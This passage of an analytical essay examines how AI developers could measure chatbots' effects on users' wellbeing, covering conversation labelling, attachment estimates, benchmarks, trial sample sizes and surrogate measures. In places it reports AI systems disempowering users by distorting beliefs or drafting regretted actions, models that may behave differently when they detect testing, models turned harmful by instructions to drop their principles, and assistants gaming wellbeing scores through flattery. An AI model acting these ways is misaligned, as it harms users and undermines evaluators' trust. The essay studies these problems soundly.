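Here N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If K is 10, a conversation with one flagged message out of 40 scores 0.25 instead of 1. This correction lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Anthropic researchers used a similar process in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). A cheap model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and described what happened in them. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could learn about common patterns without reading the conversations.

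These safeguards cover only the research, not everything a company does with its records. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, some OpenAI employees do read users' most disturbing messages, though there are too few employees to read them all.

### Checking the labels

Researchers can check a model's labels by having people rate some of the same conversations. In the Anthropic study, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement because the scales have only four levels. A model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

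Sharma and colleagues deliberately included in their check many conversations that an earlier version of the model had rated severe. This made sense because a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. But we can therefore learn little from the check about how often the model flags an ordinary conversation by mistake, and that error rate matters a great deal for rare problems. The most common of their three severe labels for potential harm applied to 0.076% of conversations. If one conversation in 2,000 received that label wrongly, about two-thirds of the conversations with the label would be mistakes.

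To be reasonably sure that the error rate was below one in 2,000, a person would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms. It would take less work to check a few hundred flagged conversations, with the users' permission, and count how many deserve the label. If only a third do, the developer should cut its estimate by two-thirds. The model also misses some conversations that deserve the label. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the first step discarded about 12% of those that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

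OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response to a distressed user was desirable. A model that closely matches one clinician's ratings may therefore match another's less closely.

Researchers can also compare labels with what users report about themselves. Phang and colleagues did this for about 400 people and found that those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the labels for loneliness, dependence and seeking support. However, their survey asked about ChatGPT, not about how people's lives were going. In the randomised trial that OpenAI and MIT ran alongside this research, participants who scored higher on a loneliness scale at the start also triggered more labels. The labels therefore reflect loneliness to some degree. But a label works as a surrogate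 measure only if changes in it track changes in loneliness, and neither comparison tested that.

### A small group of emotional users

Phang and colleagues applied about 36 million labels to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's summary of this research, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which seems to be the number of labels rather than conversations. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before.

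The research focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers put anyone who was among its 1,000 heaviest users on any day into a heavy-user group and labelled their conversations from then on. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

In November 2024, 4,076 people from the two groups answered a short pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, though only a minority of either group agreed. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users, because answering was voluntary and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

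The labels showed much larger differences between individuals. The researchers looked at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. For most labels, the typical heavy user triggered the label rarely or never, the top tenth did so regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group.

The researchers also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of labelled conversations. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a small number sloped up. These trends are hard to interpret because people joined the heavy-user group on one of their busiest days, so we would expect their use to become less intense afterwards whatever ChatGPT did. Day-to-day variation would also give some people a rising line by chance. The researchers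 could have checked whether lines that rose in the first six weeks kept rising in the next six.

Developers who have only conversation records can also mistake users' choices for the effects of a feature. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most labels were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomised trial, people assigned to use voice did not clearly show more emotional content than people assigned to type. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose to have it aloud, which would explain the difference in the records.

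### How many users are emotionally attached?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The newsletter Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million in February 2026, which would mean about 1.35 million users showing these signs if the rate had not changed. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate.

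A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each time. A small group with a lasting problem needs a different response from a large group who each have one bad week. OpenAI could distinguish the two by counting how many users flagged one week are flagged again the next, without anyone reading a message.

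OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. If the reported rate fell to 0.10% next year, the cause could be fewer attached users or stricter labelling. Running the old and new methods on the same month of conversations would show how much of the change came from the method.

The choice of what to count matters as much. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a document that an OpenAI employee shared with The New York Times. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's earlier research found that emotional engagement was rare. Both could be true, because someone can ask how to word a message to an ex without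 expressing any feeling towards the chatbot. That conversation could still affect their wellbeing, but a developer that counted only signs of attachment would miss it.

### When Claude could lead people astray

Sharma and colleagues looked for a broader problem than attachment. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Suppose the man in the new city describes a tense meeting, and Claude assures him that his manager is plotting against him. He may come away with a false belief. If he asks whether his sister is a bad person and adopts Claude's verdict, his judgement may not reflect his own values. If he sends her an angry message that Claude wrote, he may be acting against those values.

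The researchers usually couldn't see what a user believed or valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The table shows their results for 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

| Label | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
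| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had taken an action that went against their values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall average is therefore a poor measure of the risk in personal conversations. If coding made up a larger share of Claude's use each year, the average would fall even if Claude's relationship advice stayed the same.

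A rating of potential harm doesn't show that the user was harmed. The rating for severe potential to distort actions applies to someone who leaves many decisions to the AI, but a person who is too ill to plan their day may be better off doing that for a while. The vulnerability rating describes the user's state, which is often due to bereavement, abuse or debt. Claude may have made things worse for them, or it may have persuaded them to call a doctor.

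The last two rows of the table come closer to measuring actual harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to mention it. This is a good argument, but false alarms would push the rates up, and the researchers had only a handful of positive examples to test these labels on.

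### What users gave a thumbs-up

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise just because people give a thumbs-down when code fails to run. However, users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

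Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief had more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their values had far fewer. Ratings probably reflect only the harms that users notice, but this result is weak evidence for that, because the labels partly depend on how satisfied the user sounded. One sign of a false belief was thanking Claude for the insight, and one sign of a misguided action was expressing regret. We would expect grateful users to give more thumbs-up ratings than regretful ones.

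The share of rated conversations that were flagged also rose during 2025, especially from about June. New Claude models released around then may explain the rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

If developers train a preference model on choices like these, it might reward an assistant for disempowering people. To test this, the researchers invented 360 conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over a user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each and had a preference model choose the best from larger and larger sets of them. Choosing from a larger set approximates stronger training because the winning reply scores higher with the preference model.

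When Anthropic's standard preference model chose from larger sets of replies, the share of disempowering replies it chose hardly changed. If half of all replies were disempowering, a model that always avoided them would choose one from a set of five only when all five were disempowering, which happens about 3% of the time. A model that favoured them would choose them more often as the sets grew. Training with Anthropic's model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either. However, the conversations were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a mild preference in either direction.

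### Finding rare, severe harm

If an assistant severely harms one user in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that a trial with 2,000 users would include no cases. Among a billion users, there would be about 100,000.

A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had doubled the rate of such a rare harm, from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. None of the chatbot trials has come close to that size, but a large developer has enough users to run one. Phang and colleagues argue, rightly, that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it.

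Identifying the people who have been harmed is much harder. Suppose a model detects 90% of the 100,000 cases among a billion users and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the other users. It will flag 90,000 people who need help and about a million who don't, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A developer can still use such a model to narrow the billion users down to about a million, but someone then has to decide what to do about each of them.

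Missed cases can be worse than false alarms. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports on a system that was meant to warn families but did not. Sometimes a sign appears only in the conversation. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A researcher who had surveyed her family would have learned that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but not that she was having suicidal thoughts.

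### After the conversation ends

Suppose the man in the new city tells his assistant on Tuesday that he will try a choir on Thursday, and he never mentions it again. The company's records would not show whether he made three friends there or stayed at home. If he uses the assistant less in the following month, the records would look the same whether he was busy with the choir, too depressed to use it, or using a different chatbot.

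To learn how users' wellbeing changes, a company would have to ask them. It could invite users to answer questions about loneliness, mood and life satisfaction at the start and every few months afterwards, and ask for permission to link their answers to labels from their conversations. The researchers would need only a code number for each person, the labels and the answers, not the text of any conversation. Phang and colleagues linked labels to answers in a similar way, but surveyed users only once. With repeated surveys, the company could check whether people whose conversations showed increasing dependence on the assistant during the spring were lonelier by the summer than expected from their earlier answers.

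A random sample would include few of the users of most concern. At OpenAI's estimated rate, only about 15 of 10,000 users would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The developer could instead survey every user flagged by a model and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each answer from the second group 1,000 times when estimating averages for the whole service. Everyone should get the same invitation, so that nobody can tell from it whether they were flagged.

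People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and the most dependent users may be the least willing to share their conversations. Records help a little with this problem, because a developer can compare the two groups' overall use without reading what anyone who refused wrote. They also help when participants stop answering. The researchers who followed Character.AI users for a year lost touch with 743 of them. A developer with linked records could at least see which of its missing participants still talked to the assistant every night.

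Linked records have the same weakness as any panel study, because an event such as a break-up could change both a person's conversations and their loneliness. A developer could avoid this problem by randomly assigning consenting users to different versions of the assistant before the first survey.

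## How could a developer test its own promise about wellbeing?

Random assignment and linked surveys would give a developer good data, but the developer would still need to make a claim that the data could contradict. "Our assistant supports your long-term wellbeing" is not such a claim, because the developer could take credit if users ended the year happier and blame the economy if they ended it lonelier.

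Suppose a developer wants to add check-ins, in which the assistant opens a conversation by asking about something the user mentioned before. It might ask the man in the new city whether he ever went to that choir. The question might prompt him to go, or he might enjoy answering it so much that he stays home. Before the trial starts, the developer would write down six things.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
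|---|---|
| Users | Adults who talk to the assistant about personal matters at least once a week |
| Change | Check-ins switched on |
| Comparison condition | The same assistant with check-ins switched off |
| Main outcome | Loneliness on an established questionnaire |
| Period | Six months, with another survey at twelve |
| Largest acceptable harm | An increase of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) |

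The developer now claims that six months of check-ins will leave these users no more than 0.05 SD lonelier than they would have been without the check-ins, and this claim could turn out to be false.

The choice of users matters because an average can hide harm to a minority. Relationships and personal reflection come up in only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, according to an analysis of 1.1 million conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite. If check-ins made a tenth of all users 0.2 SD lonelier and didn't affect the rest, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 SD, which is within the limit.

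Setting the limit is a moral choice. An increase of 0.05 SD is half the size of the effect that Zhao and colleagues found during a two-week break from AI, and less than a third of the effect they found two weeks later. But across a billion users, it could mean millions more severely lonely people. A developer benefits from a loose limit, so people outside the company should have a say in setting it.

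### How many users the trial needs

This is what medical researchers call a non-inferiority trial. It has to show that any harm is smaller than the limit, whereas most trials test for a difference. The developer passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 0.05 SD of harm. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" would not pass, because its interval would be too wide.

Suppose check-ins in fact make no difference. The developer wants an 80% chance of passing, and no more than a 2.5% chance of passing if the true harm is 0.05 SD. The usual sample-size formula applies, with the limit in place of the effect:

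n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,280 people per group

If loneliness at the start correlates at 0.8 with loneliness at the end, adjusting for starting loneliness cuts the required sample to about 2,260 people per group. If a fifth of participants drop out, the developer has to recruit about 2,830 per group, or 5,660 in all. A service with 100 million users would need to recruit about one in 17,700 of them.

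These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| True effect of check-ins | Correlation between first and last scores | People who must finish, per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2,260 |
| None | 0.6 | 4,020 |
| 0.02 SD more loneliness | 0.8 | 6,280 |
| 0.02 SD less loneliness | 0.8 | 1,150 |

The second row may be more realistic than the first for a six-month trial, since Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.67 within four weeks. A longer questionnaire, or two surveys before the trial starts, would help.

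If 2,260 people finished in each group, the developer would pass if the measured harm were below about 0.015 SD. A result above about 0.085 SD would show that the harm exceeds the limit. Anything in between would leave the claim unproven, and the developer should say beforehand what it will do in that case, such as keeping check-ins off until it has run a larger trial.

Careless work makes this kind of trial easier to pass. If only half the people assigned check-ins receive one, an increase of 0.08 SD among those who do becomes an average increase of 0.04 SD across the group. A noisy questionnaire has a similar effect, because noise widens the spread of scores and makes the same harm a smaller fraction of an SD. Someone independent should therefore check that participants got the version they were assigned and that the questionnaire works.

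Loneliness is only one part of wellbeing. To stop itself from choosing the most flattering result afterwards, the developer could also require check-ins to pass on mood, life satisfaction, mental health and psychological needs. It wouldn't need to correct for testing five outcomes, since each added test makes it harder for a harmful version to pass. But a harmless version could fail one by chance. If the outcomes were unrelated, it would pass all five only 33% of the time, and the trial would need about 70% more people to bring that back to 80%. The actual increase would be smaller because the outcomes tend to be correlated.

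### From test conversations to a year of follow-up

Few feature ideas justify a trial of this size, so the developer would start with cheaper tests. In the first few days, it can check the assistant's responses in simulated conversations and drop any version that flatters users or discourages them from seeing friends.

The remaining versions could go into trials of two to four weeks with several hundred volunteers in each group. These trials would detect only large effects, of roughly 0.2 SD, but they would show whether people find check-ins intrusive. The developer should measure loneliness and time with other people as well as ratings, so it can later see which early measurements were informative.

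The main trial would take place in users' own accounts. The developer would invite people to a study of wellbeing, explain that they may get different versions of the assistant, and randomly assign a version to each person who agrees. It would pay them for answering surveys but not for talking to the assistant, so they could use it whenever they liked or stop using it. An outside committee should see interim results and be able to stop the trial if people in one group are getting seriously worse.

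Everyone would answer surveys again at six and twelve months, including people who had stopped using the assistant. The developer should also report how many people became much lonelier. If 7% of the comparison group did, a trial of this size could reliably detect a rise to about 9%. It would miss rarer harms, which the developer would have to look for in conversation records.

### What wellbeing benchmarks score

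Most published tests of whether AI is good for people cover only the first of these stages. HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, gives models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. It scores the answers against eight principles, including respecting users' attention and prioritising their long-term wellbeing. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports that all 15 models tested behaved acceptably on most criteria by default, but more than two-thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard the principles. This shows how easily someone can turn a model against its users, but lonely people rarely give an assistant such instructions.

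The Flourishing AI Benchmark covers more areas of life. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) asked 28 models 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have correct answers, and language models judge the replies to the rest. The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance. A model with 80 points on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh would score 66, rather than its ordinary average of 71. The best model scored 72 out of 100. A high score for relationships shows that a model's advice is consistent with research on relationships, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether people who take that advice have better relationships.

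Archiwaranguprok and colleagues included criteria from both in ImpactBench, their collection of simulated conversations. They call its 809 criteria "behavioral proxies" and acknowledge that a model can pass a test of support for users' agency without making anyone more autonomous. They also tested models without the memory, instructions and safeguards of the finished products, and could not rule out that some models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

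One of their results shows the difference between a good response and a good outcome. Models passed only 1.7% of tests for avoiding messages that invite the user to keep talking. A closing question might keep the man in the new city at his screen all evening, or it might help him work out what he wants from his manager. Experts can reasonably treat such questions as a warning sign, but a developer would have to remove them for some users and not others to find out whether people are better off without them.

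Experts also disagree about what makes a response good. When several reviewers judged the same conversations on four HumaneBench criteria, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time. They agreed least about whether the assistant was helping someone learn.

Longer tests are more realistic but have the same limit. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an essay by someone working on HumaneBench, points out that the benchmark scores single replies, while dependence develops over a relationship. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the mPACT benchmark, in which trained psychologists hold longer conversations with chatbots and include subtle signs of risk. The psychologists are still role-playing, though, so a good score is only a reason to go on to a trial. Mpathic, the company behind mPACT, also earns money by advising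 AI labs.

### Which outcomes developers report

Developers have begun to report on their users' wellbeing. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2 December 2026) covers about 2,000 Claude users. Their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. For example, it was linked to how intentional their use was.

That goes further than asking people whether they liked a response, but these are associations. Someone whose life is going well may find it easier to use any tool deliberately. The data also can't show how the same people would have fared with a different version of Claude, or without it, so no pattern in it could have shown that Anthropic had broken its promise.

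OpenAI has helped run randomised trials, including the 28-day trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues. In August 2026 it published *Better answers, broader thinking*, about an experiment with Bocconi University in which more than 1,000 students worked on a real-world assignment. Access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning each improved their work in different ways. The researchers measured coursework rather than wellbeing, but the study shows that a developer can help run a usefully large experiment and publish the result.

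Some academics want companies to report much more. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose metrics for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They would combine surveys with other records, such as sickness absence and participation in community groups. From these they calculate a Return on Flourishing:

Return on Flourishing = (flourishing afterwards − flourishing before) / resources invested

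Ruan and colleagues intend this to capture what an AI system contributes compared with what would have happened anyway, but the formula doesn't separate the two because it compares the same people before and after. In several chatbot trials, loneliness fell among people who had no chatbot, and a company using this formula could have credited the same fall to its product. Replacing the top line with the difference between two randomly assigned groups would fix the problem.

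Adding the dimensions together also requires weights, and Ruan and colleagues haven't calibrated any. With a weighted sum, higher incomes could cancel out lost friendships. They want safeguards against this, and the rule that a feature must pass on every outcome separately is one simple safeguard. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework in a field trial.

### Can a quick measurement replace the slow one?

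A developer that has to wait six months for an answer will be tempted to forecast it from ratings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out when such a forecast is valid. Their method combines two sets of data. One comes from an experiment in which researchers know who received the change and how it affected some quick measurements, but not the slow outcome. The other comes from people whose quick measurements and slow outcomes are both known, although nobody recorded who received the change. Researchers use the second set to learn how the quick measurements predict the slow outcome, then apply that prediction to both groups in the experiment. With a single quick measurement and a straight-line relationship, this comes down to

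predicted long-term effect = b × effect on the quick measurement

where b is the difference in the slow outcome that goes with one extra point on the quick one.

In an invented example, a developer's users who rate their conversations 10 points higher have wellbeing 0.1 SD higher six months later, so b is 0.01 SD per point. Check-ins raise ratings by 7.4 points, so the developer predicts that they will raise wellbeing by 0.074 SD.

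A trial could refute that prediction. If check-ins do nothing, a trial with 2,260 people per group would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.035 to 0.035 SD, which excludes 0.074. Kirk and colleagues found a similar result, in that people liked their warmer chatbots 7.4 points more but had no measurably better emotional health.

The method of Athey and colleagues relies on three assumptions:

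- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing that affects the outcomes also influenced who received the change, once researchers allow for people's recorded characteristics. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among people with the same quick measurements and the same starting characteristics, knowing who received the change tells researchers nothing more about the slow outcome. This fails if check-ins keep people at home in the evening, since the harm would bypass the rating. It can also fail if something unmeasured, such as a cheerful temperament, raises both ratings and later wellbeing.
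- **Comparability.** The quick measurements predict the slow outcome equally well in both sets of data. This fails if people used to give high ratings because the assistant had solved a problem, and now give them because it is charming.

Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate the danger. Clicks may predict purchases when adverts are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. They recommend using several quick measurements, because a change is less likely to improve all of them without improving the outcome.

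Average ratings can even rise while average wellbeing falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could please loyal customers while driving away those who were already likely to leave. Similarly, suppose check-ins raised ratings by 10 points among 90% of users without affecting their wellbeing, but lowered ratings by 5 points and wellbeing by 0.3 SD among the other 10%. The average rating would rise by 8.5 points, while average wellbeing would fall by 0.03 SD.

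Athey and colleagues also prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications when neither dataset contains both the change and the slow outcome. A developer that never runs a long trial could therefore rely on a bad surrogate for years without finding out.

The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicting them with data from three others. Employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the actual effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports similar success in predicting 18-month revenue. But early employment is much more like later employment than a rating is like loneliness, so the method may work less well for predicting loneliness from ratings.

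The experience of technology companies also supports using an early measure of the outcome itself. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome a company cares about in the long run, is often hard to beat. For a promise about loneliness, that would be the effect on loneliness after four weeks.

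The same experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but the outcomes were commercial and two months is still short. The exceptions are also worrying because they resemble the problem of flattery. When Facebook weakened its limits on clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

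A developer that had run many long trials could check whether the features that raised ratings also raised wellbeing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a statistical trap in this comparison. A group that happens to contain more cheerful people will score higher on both measures, so the two will appear related even if none of the features had any effect. The developer can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants in half, then measuring the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on wellbeing in the other. Until a developer has run that many trials, it has, as Sigerson and colleagues conclude, "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

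### Models change before the trial ends

Developers update their models so often that a model may be replaced before a six-month trial of it ends. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a feature, such as check-ins, instead. Both groups would receive every new model, but only one would have check-ins, so the result would apply across several models. If the developer also keeps revising the check-ins, the trial will measure the effect of the whole series of revisions but not of any one of them, as Sigerson and colleagues warn. That result is still useful because a promise about wellbeing covers how a company runs its product over time.

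Frequent updates create another problem, because small losses add up. Five updates that each made users 0.02 SD lonelier would together make them 0.1 SD lonelier, even though each one stayed within the limit. To detect this, the developer could keep some consenting users on an older version for a year or more, with only urgent safety fixes, and compare them with everyone else. Those users would miss some improvements, so they should be free to leave at any time.

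### Targets get gamed

If a number decides which version a company releases, its staff will look for ways to improve that number. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company whose users tend to be active on day 60 if they were active on day 7. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 no longer predicts activity on day 60 in the same way. An assistant trained to raise wellbeing scores might tell users how well they are coping, or encourage them to expect less from their friends.

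This is a strong objection to training an assistant on wellbeing scores. Ruan and colleagues would like AI systems to optimise for flourishing eventually, but they don't present their measure as ready to use as a training reward. The objection is weaker against using the scores to check an assistant trained some other way. The developer can run the survey outside the chat and withhold the answers from the people who train the model. It can also measure outcomes that flattery is less likely to change, such as how well someone does a task without the assistant.

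Even an honest developer can be misled by chance if it tests enough versions of its assistant. If it tested 20 versions that each did exactly 0.05 SD of harm, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The developer should therefore publish how many versions it tested and repeat the trial of the version that passed, using new users.

### The developer holds the data

A company that runs the trial, owns the records and profits from the result has many chances to bias it. It could stop the trial early, change the main outcome or publish nothing. The early results of Facebook's experiment with low-quality content come from a 2019 internal document, and Sigerson and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2025 paper.

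The usual safeguards from medical trials would help. The developer would publicly register the six parts of its claim and a deadline for reporting the results. A university or other outside body would assign participants, collect the survey answers and run the analysis, while the developer would supply only usage figures under code numbers. A developer could still refuse to run a trial, but once it had registered one, people would notice if no result appeared.

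Regulators could also ask for results. Rumage reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into how AI companies measure, test and monitor harm to minors. The commission could ask the same questions about adults.

### Users disagree about what is good for them

The Flourishing AI Benchmark includes faith among its seven dimensions. Many users would not want an assistant to promote faith, while others would think a list without it incomplete. Andalib Samandari, who helped develop HumaneBench, told Rumage that people in other cultures might want a humane AI to behave differently. A company that uses one list for a billion people will be wrong about what wellbeing means to many of them.

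The developer can reduce this problem by asking users to judge. At the start, participants would write down what they hoped to do in the coming months. After six months, they would see those aims again, along with how many hours they had spent with the assistant and what they had mostly used it for. They would then say whether they would choose the same pattern of use again. This turns the phrase "endorse on reflection" in Claude's constitution into a survey question. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* similarly hold that people who have learned how a technology affects their daily lives are the best judges of whether it still benefits them.

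Later endorsement is an imperfect outcome because people tend to defend choices they have already made, and someone emotionally dependent on an assistant may endorse it because they dread losing it. Asking again after a week without the assistant might help with both problems. Users also can't know how they would have fared otherwise, so the developer should compare the two groups by the share of people who endorse their use. If about 70% endorsed it, a trial with 2,260 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points.

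The two kinds of outcome could conflict. Check-ins might make people 0.1 SD lonelier even if most of them said they would make the same choice again. Nobody can notice an effect that small in their own life, so high endorsement shouldn't override a failed result on loneliness. It would be better for the developer to tell users the result and let them switch check-ins off. If most users still kept check-ins on after learning this, the developer would have a much better case for offering the feature.

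### Effects on people who never joined

The man's sister may get fewer calls because of a trial she never agreed to join. A trial that assigns individuals and surveys only them would miss this effect, along with any change in how a whole office or class behaves.

Developers could study this by assigning whole workplaces or university departments to different versions, or to having an assistant a few months later than others, and surveying everyone there whether or not they use it. Such trials need more people because colleagues resemble each other. The required number rises by a factor of

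1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people surveyed in each workplace and ρ is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between workplaces. With 50 people in each and ρ at 0.02, the factor is 1.98. The check-in trial would then need about 4,480 people per group, or 90 workplaces with check-ins and 90 without. A company that sells its assistant to thousands of employers could find that many, though it would need the consent of the staff as well as their managers.
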